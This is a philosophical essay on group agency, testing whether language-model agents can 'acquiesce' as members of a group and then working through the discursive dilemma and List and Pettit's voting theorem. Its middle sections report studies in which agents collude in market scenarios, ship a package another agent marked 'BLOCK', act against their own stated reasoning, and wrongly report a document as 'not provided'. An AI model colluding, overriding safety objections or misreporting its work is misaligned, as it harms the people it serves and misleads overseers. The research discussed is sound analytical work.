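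Sasaki and colleagues also measured how long the choice takes. They offered lone ants and colonies a good nest, a poor nest (one with a wider entrance) or both. If the decision-maker compares the two options, having both should slow it down. If support instead builds separately for each option, and the first to gather enough is chosen, having both should speed it up. Suppose a colony offered only the good nest always takes 120 minutes to move in, and one offered only the poor nest takes 100 or 200 minutes, equally often. If support builds separately, a colony offered both would move into the poor nest in 100 minutes half the time and into the good nest in 120 minutes the other half. The average is 110 minutes, shorter than the average for either nest alone.

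Lone ants took longer with two nests than with one, while colonies took less time. Both differences were barely significant (p = 0.04 in each case, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in twenty-five). The colonies' results for each nest are more persuasive. A race should shorten moves into the poor nest far more than moves into the good one, as in the invented figures. Colonies did move into the poor nest faster when the good one was also available (p = 0.01), with no detectable change for the good nest.

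Ant colonies sometimes make worse choices than lone ants. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) had ants choose the darker of two nests. Colonies did better when the nests were almost equally dark. When the difference was obvious, lone ants chose correctly 90% of the time and colonies only about 80%, according to National Geographic's *Madness of crowds single ants beat colonies at easy choices*. One plausible reason is that ants that have found the worse nest recruit others to it before any ant has seen the better one, which multiplies the early mistake.

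All these comparisons have two limitations. Worker ants rarely decide anything alone, as Sasaki and colleagues point out, so an isolated ant is in an abnormal situation. Colonies also depend on positive feedback, whose best strength varies with the number of options, so they might still choose inconsistently among other arrangements of nests. The comparisons still show that a colony's preferences can differ from those of its ants, and the results can be explained without assuming that an ant knows what her colony is trying to do.

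### How mechanical is an ant?

A biologist might object that "more or less mechanical" is a poor description of insects. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* explains that each bee responds to local information in her own way, depending on her genes, her motivational state and what she has found. Ants remember, too. An ant that forgot each nest as soon as she left it would settle sooner with two nests than with one, so the slowness of the lone ants in the timing experiment suggests that they were keeping track of the nests. A single worker can also do the colony's whole job of inspecting nests, choosing one and carrying the brood there. *Individual versus collective cognition* contrasts insects with neurons because a single insect can often process information that matters to the entire colony.

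Colonies also revise their priorities. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* describes a study in which Sasaki and Pratt let 54 colonies choose among nests that differed in entrance size and interior darkness. They found that experience changed which of these features the ants prioritized.

Pettit's account allows for variation among the parts, however, because the variation can belong to the mechanism. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* recounts experiments suggesting that each ant has her own threshold for accepting a nest, and a computer simulation indicated that this variety lets a colony choose well without any ant comparing nests. For example, suppose ten ants have thresholds from 1 to 10. A nest of quality 8 satisfies eight of them and a nest of quality 5 satisfies five, so the better nest gets more recruiters. If all ten had a threshold of 4, both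 nests would satisfy every ant and the colony couldn't tell them apart.

Ants' memory and learning are harder to reconcile with the word "mechanical", so it might be better to drop the word. The contrast with a company depends on whether members recognise that they are contributing to something the group does, and go along with it. An ant may remember nests, learn from experience and differ from her sisters without recognising that she contributes to anything the colony does. On this reading, evidence of insect intelligence doesn't undermine the contrast.

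A sled dog is not much like a cell or an employee, and Pettit offers no third category of part. The dog learns, has moods, gets on with some of the team better than others, and can refuse to pull, so we would hesitate to say that it has no discretion. We would also hesitate to say that it foresees that its pulling will help the expedition reach the coast. The components of an AI system might also fit neither category.

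### People on autopilot

The opposite objection is that humans are more like ants than Pettit allows. He concedes that we are susceptible to "all sorts of subconscious priming and prompting". Audiences start clapping in time without anyone deciding to, and a cashier can scan groceries for an hour while thinking about something else.

Such habits are compatible with acquiescence. The cashier would stop if a colleague told her the shop had recalled the product in her hand, and if she didn't, her manager could reasonably ask why. Pettit requires that her contribution not be a reflex beyond her control, and doing it without attention doesn't make it one. She also knows, whenever she thinks about it, that she is working for the shop.

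His argument less clearly excludes a mechanism like the flock's. His premise is about how we think of our contributions, and people can be wrong about what moves them. In a smoke-filled theatre, for example, everyone might head for any exit they glimpse and otherwise stay close to their neighbours. Afterwards each might sincerely say, "I thought the door was that way," and take responsibility for having gone there. They would regard their movements as their own acts even if those two dispositions completely explained the crowd's path.

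A person's contribution to a group can also fall between reflex and acquiescence. A courier may deliver sealed parcels for a spy ring that he takes to be a bakery. He acts deliberately and is responsible for what he does, but he doesn't foresee that he is helping the ring. Pettit can say that the courier is a tool of the ring and not a member, and that the real members know what they are doing. But suppose everyone in the ring is in the courier's position, because its founder, now dead, arranged for each person's innocent errand to set off someone else's. If the ring still found new routes whenever the police closed one, it would look like an agent made up of people, even though nobody was acquiescing in it.

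Such a ring is conceivable, so Pettit's claim is safer as a general fact about human organisations than as a necessary truth. He seems to intend it that way, since he calls the role of acquiescence "a matter of common observation". The general claim is very plausible. The ring would probably fail the first time an errand went wrong in a way its founder hadn't foreseen, because nobody in it would know what the errand was for. The theatre crowd can find a door, but it can do even less than the ring. A company has to negotiate leases, answer lawsuits and replace a bankrupt supplier, and it is hard to see how people could do these things in its name without knowing that they were acting for it.

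## Whether language-model agents can acquiesce

Applying the idea of acquiescence to the components of an AI system extends Pettit's account of human groups, perhaps further than he would accept. To apply it at all, we need something we can check. Members of a group knowingly play their own parts and accept that the others play theirs, which suggests four questions to ask about any component:

1. Does it represent what the group requires of it?
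2. Does it foresee that what it does will contribute to something the group does?
3. Does it take account of the other components' roles?
4. Could it object or refuse?

Pettit counts people as members even when they have no acceptable alternative. The fourth question still doesn't seem too demanding, because even an exploited worker can put down her tools. Pettit rules out only contributions that are reflexes beyond the person's control, and a component that sometimes objects for a good reason probably isn't acting on such a reflex.

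### Three ways to fill one role

Suppose C's job in the patch system is to test each patch and report to A and B. The developer could fill this role with a fixed script that runs a list of tests and posts the results. She could also use a trained control policy, which is a function that maps what a machine senses to what it does. A learning algorithm adjusts this function over many trials to earn a higher score. Or she could use a language-model agent and describe its role to it in words.

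| Question | Fixed script | Trained control policy | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents the requirement? | No, only its programmer did | Only implicitly, in habits that earned a high score | Yes, as text that it can apply to new cases |
| Foresees its contribution? | No | At most as a predicted score | Can describe it, but may not act accordingly |
| Takes account of others' roles? | No | Adjusts to the partners it trained with | Sometimes, especially if its instructions spell them out |
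| Could object or refuse? | Can only stop with an error | No, unless training gave it such an action | Yes, and some do |

A more elaborate script would do better than the table suggests. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes an older tradition of software agents that run on explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans. A programmer could give such an agent an entry for its own role, a list of everyone else's roles, and a rule for rejecting tasks outside its duties. The agent would pass a version of all four tests, but only in situations its programmer had anticipated.

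The control policy is the closest of the three to an ant. If the developer trained three policies together, C's would be finely tuned to what A and B tend to do, but she would have to retrain it to give it a new role, because she couldn't just tell it about one. It might still coordinate very well with the others. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 comparison in which agents trained together by trial and error outperformed language models at planning. Good coordination is therefore poor evidence of acquiescence.

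Bădică and colleagues point out that telling a language model something in a prompt doesn't change the model. The information affects only the current session. So if anything acquiesces in being the tester, it is the running agent, with its instructions and memory, and not the underlying model.

### Is training like evolution?

The obvious argument that language-model agents cannot acquiesce is that training gives a model its dispositions much as evolution gave ants theirs. A developer adjusts billions of numbers until the model reliably follows its instructions. On this view, following a role description is another automatic disposition, triggered by text rather than by a bee's dance or a crowded nest.

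The objection that language-model agents are only trained to follow instructions would also count against people. Evolution and upbringing made us ready to follow instructions, and employers train us further. Where a disposition came from matters less than what it now responds to. A developer can reorganise language-model agents by editing a few paragraphs of their instructions, much as a company reorganises its staff with a memo. Membership also doesn't require willingness, so it doesn't matter that the agents never wanted the job.

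Responding to a memo can't be sufficient, though, because a script that reads its settings from a file also changes its behaviour when someone edits the text. An agent should differ from such a script in cases that the text doesn't cover. Suppose C discovers that it has been testing last week's version of the patch, which its instructions don't mention. An agent that foresees how A and B will use its report would rerun the tests or at least warn them, while the script would post the results as usual.

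The agent should also respond the same way to different wordings with the same meaning. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents often don't. They say that small changes in phrasing can produce very different outputs, and conclude that we shouldn't treat these systems as normal agents. To the extent that an agent's conduct depends on the wording of its role description rather than the meaning, the description works more like a trigger than like something the agent understands and goes along with.

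La Malfa and colleagues make a different objection. They adopt a standard from earlier research, under which an intelligent agent reacts to its surroundings, takes initiative, and interacts socially with other agents by competing, negotiating or cooperating. They grant language models the first two abilities but not the third. Developers mostly train the models in isolation to answer users, then script their roles in prompts and let an orchestrator or a fixed workflow produce the cooperation. La Malfa and colleagues argue that many so-called multi-agent systems lack autonomy and social interaction, and that some of the problems these systems address would be better handled by ensembles, which combine the outputs of many independent components.

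I think this is right about many systems, but it is mainly an objection to their design. If A, B and C never see each other's work and a program counts their votes, they have little to go along with. The same would be true of three people who answered a poll by post. If the models had to rely on each other's reports, it would again be an open question whether they can acquiesce.

Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, object that current systems have no explicit model of roles, norms or commitments, and only a rudimentary model of what other agents believe and want. In their example, someone who hopes to avoid a visitor has his personal agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. He wants an answer only if the host's agent can look it up, but that agent might instead ask the visitor and mention who wants to know. If it did, it would have understood the words of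 the request but not its own role in the situation.

We can find out whether a component's conduct tracks its role by watching what it does. The lack of an explicit model doesn't settle the question, since we couldn't find a list of a human clerk's commitments by examining his brain either.

Even if language-model agents behaved perfectly, there would still be disagreement about what acquiescence requires. If foresight is like the "beliefs" of Pettit's table robot, a component foresees its contribution when one of its internal states tracks that contribution and guides its behavior, and language-model agents can qualify. But Pettit's argument about people also relies on their seeing themselves as responsible for what they contribute. If acquiescence requires that too, a model's statement "I take responsibility" is very weak evidence, because the model learned from human writing in which people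 often say such things. The rest of this section uses the less demanding reading because it is the one we can test with the available evidence.

### How agents treat their roles

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 records of seven multi-agent systems working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Human experts first identified 14 kinds of failure from about 150 records, and a language model then labelled the full set. The percentages below sum to 100 across the list, so they are shares of all failures found, not of all runs.

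| Kind of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Acting against reasoning just given | 13.2% |
| Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| Assuming something wrong instead of asking | 6.8% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Withholding important information | 0.85% |

Agents seldom disobeyed their roles outright, but that doesn't show they accepted them, because a fixed script never disobeys its role either. The 13.2% figure for mismatches between reasoning and action is more informative. When an agent reasons its way to one action and takes another, its account of what it ought to do isn't guiding its action, even if it can recite its role well.

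In ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company, the product officer disobediently ended a conversation without the chief executive's agreement. When Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the final say, the task success rate rose by 9.4%. The product officer may have been willing to defer but not been told clearly enough to do so, or the change may have left it no alternative.

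An agent can also drift out of its role gradually. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran over 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents with assigned roles, mostly in commercial settings. Agents often dropped their own role and began to mirror their partner, at rates that depended on the model and the setting and reached 70%. Models that reason at length before answering still did so in 32.8% of conversations, and more reasoning didn't help. The problem appeared after seven or more turns, and requiring the agents to answer in a structured format reduced it to 9%. This drift gives some reason to doubt that the agents understood their roles in the first place.

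These studies used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o for ChatDev. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) tested recent ones, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, in more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. Each agent had private documents, acted for a different person or organisation, and could reach the others only by message. In the legal scenarios, a lead agent had to assemble a document with help from two to four specialists. The researchers varied whether the task description identified the specialist who held the missing papers.

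When it did, the lead usually wrote to that specialist. When it didn't, the lead often contacted nobody, although it could look up every specialist in a directory. One agent wrote in its final report that an expert's report was "not provided", although another agent had it. A junior lawyer who noticed that a report was missing would ask around the office without being told to. The leads seem to have represented the task as stated, without working out what the other agents were there for.

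There is also evidence on the other side. When one agent asked a colleague to analyse a contract, the colleague replied, "I do NOT hold the prime contract," and suggested that the file was probably on the first agent's own machine. The reply took account of which agent had the file. In market scenarios whose instructions encouraged buyers to collude, some models colluded almost every time and others consistently refused. So at least some language-model agents can decline a part that their instructions invite them to play.

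One software scenario closely resembles our patch example. An agent responsible for security marked a malicious package "BLOCK", and the agent responsible for the release shipped it anyway. The first agent played its part by objecting. The second failed on the passive side of acquiescence, because it didn't treat the other's role as relevant to its own. People override safety officers too, though, and nothing in the system made "BLOCK" binding.

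Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues caution that their results show which failures occur, but not how often they would occur with other models or software. Their agents also worked for separate parties, so a team with one employer might do better. But the legal agents had trouble with the second and third questions even though they had shared interests.

### A matter of degree

It seems that a component can acquiesce more or less fully, as people do. A new recruit may know only that he has to guard a door, while his sergeant knows what is behind it and who will relieve him. Pettit allows for this, since he requires only that members foresee contributing something to the group.

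A developer could measure how far an agent exceeds this minimum by changing what she tells it about its contribution. If C foresees its contribution, it should test most carefully when she says that its report will decide whether the patch goes out. When she says that B has already run the same tests, it should look for something B missed, and when she says that the patch has been withdrawn, it should ask whether to continue. As a control, she also rewords the instructions without changing their meaning, which should not change what C does. The more reliably C responds to the real changes and ignores the rewording, the stronger the case for calling it a member.

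I expect current agents to do well when the relevant fact is in their instructions, and worse when they have to infer it from their position in the system. If so, they meet the minimum in some situations but not in others. This may describe language-model agents better than a single verdict on all of them, and it also fits the sled dog from the previous section.

### Preferences of their own

A human member has purposes apart from the group's. A clerk, for example, wants his wages and can weigh them against the company's demands. If a model had no consistent preferences, it would be hard to identify what was going along with the group.

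Consistency here mostly means avoiding cycles, such as choosing X over Y, Y over Z, and then Z over X. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested for this in 20 models from ten providers. Each model chose between two tasks and then had to start on the one it picked, so its choice had a consequence. More capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. Nearly all the models preferred explaining a concept to recommending a product, and they chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious than when it was creative. Since developers often reward models for doing tedious work, the researchers doubt that training aims explain this aversion to tedium. Several models also strongly favoured whichever option was in a certain position, and the researchers corrected for this statistically.

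Other results on whether models choose consistently are mixed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' choices among investments meet standard consistency requirements perfectly or almost perfectly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes earlier findings of cyclic preferences and of choices that changed with the order or wording of the options. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options. Describing the same choice in a different setting shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and hardly affected others.

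In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the setting in which five models made over 1.2 million choices. The models chose either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, they ranked 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture. The researchers compared every pair of contexts for each model and trait, and 37% of these 300 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most, with 33 out of 60, and the small Llama 8B had the fewest, with 15. In another experiment, the rates at which models traded one outcome against another, such as lives in different regions, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5 between contexts.

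At first sight this conflicts with the finding that capable models are more consistent. But Wang and colleagues measured consistency within one setting, and Trhlik and colleagues measured it between settings. A capable model could have well-ordered preferences in each role it takes on, and different ones in different roles. (With only five models in the second study, the link to capability is tentative.)

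Language-model agents may be unusual members because their preferences may come largely from the role itself, whereas a clerk brings the same wish for wages to every job. Such an agent could still foresee its contribution, and so meet Pettit's minimum. But it might have little of its own to weigh against what the group requires, which makes its acquiescence less informative than a person's. When employees keep working for a company, we learn something about how they weigh it against their other options, but an agent that goes along with its instructions may not be considering any others.

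### Many copies of one model

If A, B and C all run on the same model, it isn't obvious whether the system has three possible members or one. Perrier and Bennett point out that agents running on one model at once may be hard to tell apart from each other or from the model.

The difficulty is most serious for a bare model, but our three agents have separate contexts, roles and permissions. C's context describes what C is supposed to do, so C could foresee its contribution even though A didn't foresee its own. This suggests counting running agents rather than models, just as identical twins on a committee count as two members even if they always vote the same way.

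Counting separate processes could also mislead. The philosopher Rovane argues that a group of people who reason together as a unit can be an individual agent, with thoughts and actions made up of parts of its members' lives. If that is correct, the number of human bodies doesn't determine the number of agents, and the number of running programs presumably doesn't either. If an agent starts three copies of itself to read three long files and then merges their notes, it seems more natural to call this one agent doing three things at once than a group with three members. If the copies have opposing assignments, keep separate notes and can reject each other's conclusions, it is more natural to call them three agents.

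Even if copies count as separate members, they may not provide separate opinions. Suppose each agent has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a patch safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104,$$

or about 10%. If the copies always make the same mistakes, it remains 20%, and the second and third agents add nothing. Real copies will be somewhere in between. Using different models may help less than one would hope, because Wang and colleagues cite research showing that different models' outputs also resemble each other much more than different people's do.

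Refusals may be correlated as well. In the market scenarios that Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues ran, whether buyers colluded depended on which model they ran on. A company planning a fraud has to worry that one of its fifty accountants will object, but it would have much less to worry about if it used fifty copies of a compliant model.

### What turns on the answer

Whether an AI system is an agent doesn't depend on whether its components acquiesce, and the same is true of an ant colony. Showing that no component of a system understands its role therefore wouldn't show that the system is harmless.

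The answer matters more for how a developer could change such a system. If the components respond to what they are told about the group, she can correct the system by changing its charter. An attacker might also redirect it with a forged instruction, which would have no effect on policies that don't process text. If the components run on fixed dispositions, she would have to retrain them or change their surroundings. She also couldn't count on any of them to object to a bad plan unless she had built in that objection.

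Whether a language-model agent can acquiesce doesn't settle whether it can be blamed. The agent could be a member in the sense used here and still fail List's further test of moral agency, in which case it wouldn't be a fit object of blame.

Acquiescence also affects how much weight a system's statements about itself deserve. Pettit holds that when members accept someone as speaking for their group, that person's statements settle what the group believes rather than merely report it, because the members will then act accordingly. Suppose the patch system announces, "We judge this patch to be safe." If A, B and C treat the announcement as settling how they are to proceed, the announcement can help make itself true. If they ignore it, it is at best a report of what the system believes, and an observer would learn more from watching what the system does with the patch.

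## How members' judgments become a group's judgment

Before agents can treat a statement such as "We judge this patch to be safe" as settling how to proceed, some method must determine what the statement will be. The obvious method, a majority vote on each question, can produce contradictory group judgments even when each voter's own judgments are consistent.

### Consistent voters, inconsistent majorities

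Suppose A thinks the patch fixes the fault (*p*) but isn't safe to deploy. C thinks it is safe (*q*) but doubts that it fixes the fault. B accepts both *p* and *q*.

| Agent | Does it fix the fault? (*p*) | Is it safe? (*q*) | Both? (*p and q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A and B form a majority for *p*, B and C form a majority for *q*, and A and C form a majority against "*p and q*". A system that adopted all three results as its judgments would tell users that the patch works and that it is safe, but would withhold it because it judged that the patch was not both effective and safe.

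Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a puzzle about courts, which *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) takes from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges have to find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. If the judges divide as A, B and C do, the defendant wins when they vote on liability and loses when they vote on the two issues separately. Pettit argues in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the same ambiguity affects the ideal of deciding things by public debate, since people who have debated the premises could vote on either the premises or the conclusion.

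A group can even accept every condition for a decision that all its members oppose. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and are considering whether to give up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do this only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition and accepts the other two, so each condition passes by two votes to one, although all three workers oppose giving up the rise.

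The votes can take place at different times. In another of their examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Agents that share a log of past verdicts are in a similar position, because each new vote has to fit with those verdicts.

A rough calculation suggests that the problem needn't be rare. Suppose a patch really is both effective and safe, and each agent independently judges each point correctly 80% of the time. An agent then accepts both points with probability 0.64, only *p* with probability 0.16, and only *q* with probability 0.16. The dilemma needs one agent of each kind, in any of six arrangements, so its probability is

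$$6 \times 0.64 \times 0.16 \times 0.16 \approx 0.098,$$

or about one good patch in ten. It would never arise among copies of a model that always made the same mistakes.

### When a contradiction is nobody's mistake

Townsend describes a television station that asks three viewers whether it should show Olympic diving in place of one of two regular programmes. Two want the diving, but two oppose dropping the first programme and two oppose dropping the second. The viewers haven't made a mistake, but the station can't follow all three majorities, each of which is a different pair of viewers.

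One could say the same about the judges. Calling the court irrational seems to assume that the court is a single thing that ought to be consistent, which is what Pettit is trying to establish. Townsend answers for him by appealing to the judges' common purpose. They have to award damages or refuse them, and a contradictory set of judgments can't guide them to do either. Townsend notes that the viewers would face the same problem if they bought the station together.

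If the votes of A, B and C only advise a human engineer who makes the decision, she can treat the contradiction as useful information about where they disagree. But if the votes control the release tool and the messages to users, the system needs a way to resolve the contradiction.

### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit prove that a family of voting rules fails in the same way as majority voting, so switching to another of these rules doesn't solve the problem.

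Their theorem concerns a group of at least two members and a list of propositions that includes *p*, *q*, "*p and q*" and the negation of each. For short, call the negation of "*p and q*" "not both". A member's judgment set contains every proposition on the list that the member accepts. List and Pettit assume that each member's set has three properties, and they want the group's set to have them too:

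- It is *complete* if, for every proposition on the list, it contains either that proposition or its negation.
- It is *consistent* if it never contains both a proposition and its negation.
- It is *deductively closed* if it contains every proposition on the list that follows logically from others in the set.

Consistency is a weak requirement here. The set containing *p*, *q* and "not both" meets it, because no member is the negation of another. Deductive closure is needed to show that the set is contradictory, since *p* and *q* entail "*p and q*", which contradicts "not both".

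An aggregation rule takes the members' judgment sets and returns one set for the group. List and Pettit impose three conditions on it:

- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of members' judgment sets, provided that each set is complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if the members exchange judgment sets among themselves.
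- *Systematicity*: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem is that no aggregation rule satisfying these three conditions always gives the group a complete, consistent and deductively closed set of judgments.

To prove it, suppose there were such a rule. Systematicity means that the verdict on a proposition depends only on which members accept it, and anonymity means that only the number of those members matters. Any two propositions with the same number of supporters must therefore get the same verdict.

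Now let the number of members, $n$, be odd and at least three. Three of them judge as A, B and C do. That leaves an even number, $n-3$. Let half of these accept both *p* and *q*, and let the other half reject both, which means that they accept "not both". The supporters of *p* are A, B and the first half of the rest, so their number is

$$2 + \frac{n-3}{2} = \frac{n+1}{2}.$$

B, C and the same half support *q*. A, C and the other half support "not both". All three propositions have $(n+1)/2$ supporters, so the group must accept all of them or none.

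If the group accepts *p*, *q* and "not both", deductive closure requires it to accept "*p and q*" as well, which is inconsistent with "not both". If it accepts none of the three, completeness requires it to accept "*p and q*", because it has rejected the negation. Deductive closure then requires it to accept *p*, which it has also rejected, so neither case is possible.

If $n$ is even, let half the members accept *p* and the other half accept its negation. The two propositions have equally many supporters, so the group accepts both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete. List and Pettit's proof uses a tie over "*p and q*", but a tie over *p* is enough.

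The proof does not depend on where the threshold for acceptance lies. If the patch system required unanimity, it would have no judgment on any of the three questions. Even a rule that accepted whatever a minority supported would produce a contradiction, because it would accept "*p and q*" on B's vote and the negation of *p* on C's.

Majority voting can still work under the theorem, for example when A, B and C all agree. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no judgments, because List and Pettit set degrees of confidence aside. Suppose A, B and C instead report probabilities, and each is certain of its own judgments in the table. The averages are 2/3 for *p*, 2/3 for *q* and 1/3 for "*p and q*", which are coherent. The dilemma returns if the system counts every average above 1/2 as a "yes". The system could avoid this by basing its release decision on the probability of "*p and q*" alone, but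 it would then have no yes-or-no judgment about safety to give a worried user.

### Ways out and their costs

Every solution drops at least one of the requirements. The table applies five solutions to the votes of A, B and C.

| Way out | Main requirement given up | What happens to the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Vote only on *p* and *q*, and deduce the rest | Systematicity | Released |
| Vote in a fixed order, with earlier results binding | Systematicity | Depends on the order |
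| Let one agent decide | Anonymity | Released only if that agent is B |
| Require more than two-thirds support | Completeness | No judgment, so not released |
| Vote only when the members' views line up | Universal domain | No vote, because these views don't |

Voting on the premises lets the group give reasons for its decision, but it releases a patch that two of the three agents think the charter forbids. Whether this is a bad result depends partly on which mistakes matter more. If each agent is right 80% of the time on each point, voting on the premises releases about 80% of good patches, compared with 70% if the agents vote directly on "*p and q*". But it also releases about 9% of patches that fix the fault but are unsafe, compared with 7% for the direct vote. A developer who fears a bad release more than a delay might reasonably prefer the direct vote.

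It may also be unclear which propositions are the premises. List and Pettit note that people can find a compound claim easier to judge than its parts. An engineer who has watched a trial release go smoothly may be more confident that the patch is both effective and safe than she is in any explanation of why. Voting on premises also gives members a reason to misreport their views if they care mainly about the outcome.

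If the system takes questions in a fixed order, the agents vote on a question only when earlier results haven't already settled it. Let *p* be "the patch fixes the fault" and *q* be "the patch is safe". If the agents vote on *p* and then *q*, both pass, and the system releases the patch. If they vote on "*p and q*" first, it fails. If they vote on *p* next, it passes, and the system has to conclude that the patch is unsafe, although most of the agents think it is safe. If they vote on *q* next instead, the system has to conclude that the patch doesn't fix the fault. List (2002) proves that a strong form of this dependence on order occurs exactly when the attitudes behind the votes violate a condition he calls strong consistency.

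Whoever chooses the order therefore has considerable power over the outcome. If the charter fixes the order in advance, the system can still have stable judgments. If the agents simply vote on whichever report arrives first, the system would probably fail the earlier test in which a developer reorders the messages. A fixed order is also rigid, because a group that always treats earlier votes as binding can't give up one of those judgments when it sees where they lead. Pettit observes, in a passage that Townsend quotes, that a person in that position may do better to give up a belief than to accept the conclusion.

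If one member dictates the group's judgments, they are as consistent as that member's own, but the group loses what the other members have found out unless the dictator listens to them. The group may also cease to be a group agent in an interesting sense, since, as Pettit suggests, we could describe the arrangement as one individual who has acquired extra hands. List and Pettit describe a milder version in which someone steps in only when the members' votes conflict, and the members can appeal. They think company directors implicitly have roughly this authority.

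Requiring more than two-thirds support prevents contradictions when the patch system votes on three issues. If the system accepts a judgment on each issue, each judgment is rejected by fewer than a third of the members. The dissenters therefore can't include everyone, so at least one member accepts all three judgments. That member is consistent, so the group's judgments are too. With $k$ issues, the required share is more than $(k-1)/k$, or over 90% for ten issues. List and Pettit expect that most groups with such a rule would rarely decide anything. The patch system could tolerate this better than most, since it can withhold an undecided patch and run more tests, provided that the fault isn't doing much damage in the meantime.

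*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) defines views as lined up if the members can stand in a row so that, on every proposition, all who accept it are on one side of all who reject it. If A accepted both points, B only *p*, and C neither, their views would line up in that order. The majority would then agree with B, the middle member, on everything, so the group would be as consistent as B is. This works for any odd number of members. In the dilemma, no order lines up the three agents' views. Discussion might bring them into line, but it isn't guaranteed to.

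### The straw vote

Pettit prefers a procedure that begins with majority voting and lets the members revise the results. He sets it out in five steps:

1. The members vote on each issue as it arises.
2. They check whether the result is consistent with their earlier results.
3. If it is, they adopt it provisionally.
4. If it isn't, they identify the smallest set of results that conflict.
5. They remove the conflict by rejecting one or more of these results.

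A, B and C would provisionally adopt *p* and then *q*. Their vote against "*p and q*" conflicts with adopting both, so they would have to reconsider all three results.

Discussing the conflict lets the members examine the evidence behind their votes. Suppose A voted against *q* because the patch corrupted saved files in a test that only A ran. When A shares the result, B and C should give up *q* and the system should withhold the patch. Suppose instead that C voted against *p* only because it had tested last week's version. C should then give up its objection, and if the new version passes its tests, the majority will support a release. The original votes are the same in both cases, so no rule based only on the votes could distinguish them.

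Pettit allows many variations. For example, a committee could check for consistency, or list the consistent combinations and let all the members choose among them. The four combinations for *p* and *q* are both, only *p*, only *q*, and neither. Such a vote wouldn't immediately help A, B and C, because each would choose a different combination. Pettit accepts that a group may fail to resolve a conflict, in which case it fails as a group agent and may have to dissolve.

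To be consistent, the group has to endorse at least one proposition that a majority voted against, so its judgments can't simply mirror its members' votes issue by issue. He infers from this that the group has "a mind of its own". But B and C might change their minds about *q*, and then the group's final judgment again agrees with what most of its members think. The group's judgments differ from its members' considered ones only if B and C still believe *q* but agree to proceed on the assumption that it is false.

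The last step of the procedure is also in tension with the stability that Pettit requires, because he describes the choice of which result to reject as relatively free. If A, B and C would drop *q* while a different trio with the same evidence would drop *p*, there may be no fact about what the group as such would have concluded. Pettit can accept some indeterminacy, but a group with a lot of it would resemble the bathers on the beach. A charter could reduce the indeterminacy with a rule for such conflicts, such as withholding the patch until someone has repeated the disputed tests. But each such rule leaves the members less free to respond to the details of a case.

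### Authorised and constructed voices

Members of a group need some way to identify the group's judgments and act on them, however those judgments are reached. Pettit begins with a simple arrangement described by the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in which a company of merchants appoints a single spokesperson. The spokesperson decides what the company should seek and what it should take as true, updates these decisions when necessary, and assigns tasks to the members. The spokesperson may manage the company directly or set up routines and intervene only when they fail.

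A spokesperson's words differ from a reporter's because they can establish a group's plan. When the board of a bakery chain resolves to open on Sundays, the resolution becomes the chain's plan because the managers then change the rotas and order more flour. The resolution needn't match an existing plan, whereas a journalist who writes that the chain plans to open on Sundays may be wrong about the plan.

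Acquiescence makes this possible. Members who acquiesce intend to do what the group requires when they act in its name, and they let the voice determine what that is. If the voice attributes a belief to the group, they are to act on that belief when doing the group's business. Insofar as they do, the belief guides what the group does, as a belief must. If the bakery managers ignored the board and kept the shops shut, the board's resolution would not guide what the group did. Pettit likewise treats the voice as binding on members only as long as they don't leave or rebel.

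Hobbes thought that a majority vote could play the same role as a spokesperson. Pettit calls both voices ready-made because the group can use the spokesperson's will or the vote count without further work. The discursive dilemma shows that the majority's voice isn't a reliable guide. Members who use a straw vote have to construct a voice instead, by turning their conflicting votes into something they can follow. A constructed voice still gets its authority from the members' acquiescence.

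Software could connect a voice to action without any acquiescence. For example, a script could read the verdict in the patch system's log and release the patch whenever the verdict is "yes". Pettit thinks human beings can't form group agents this mechanically, but his treatment of ant colonies suggests that other things might. The script's drawback is that it connects the verdict to only one action. Agents that treat the group's verdict as settling how they should proceed could also apply it when a user asks whether the patch is safe to install on an old machine.

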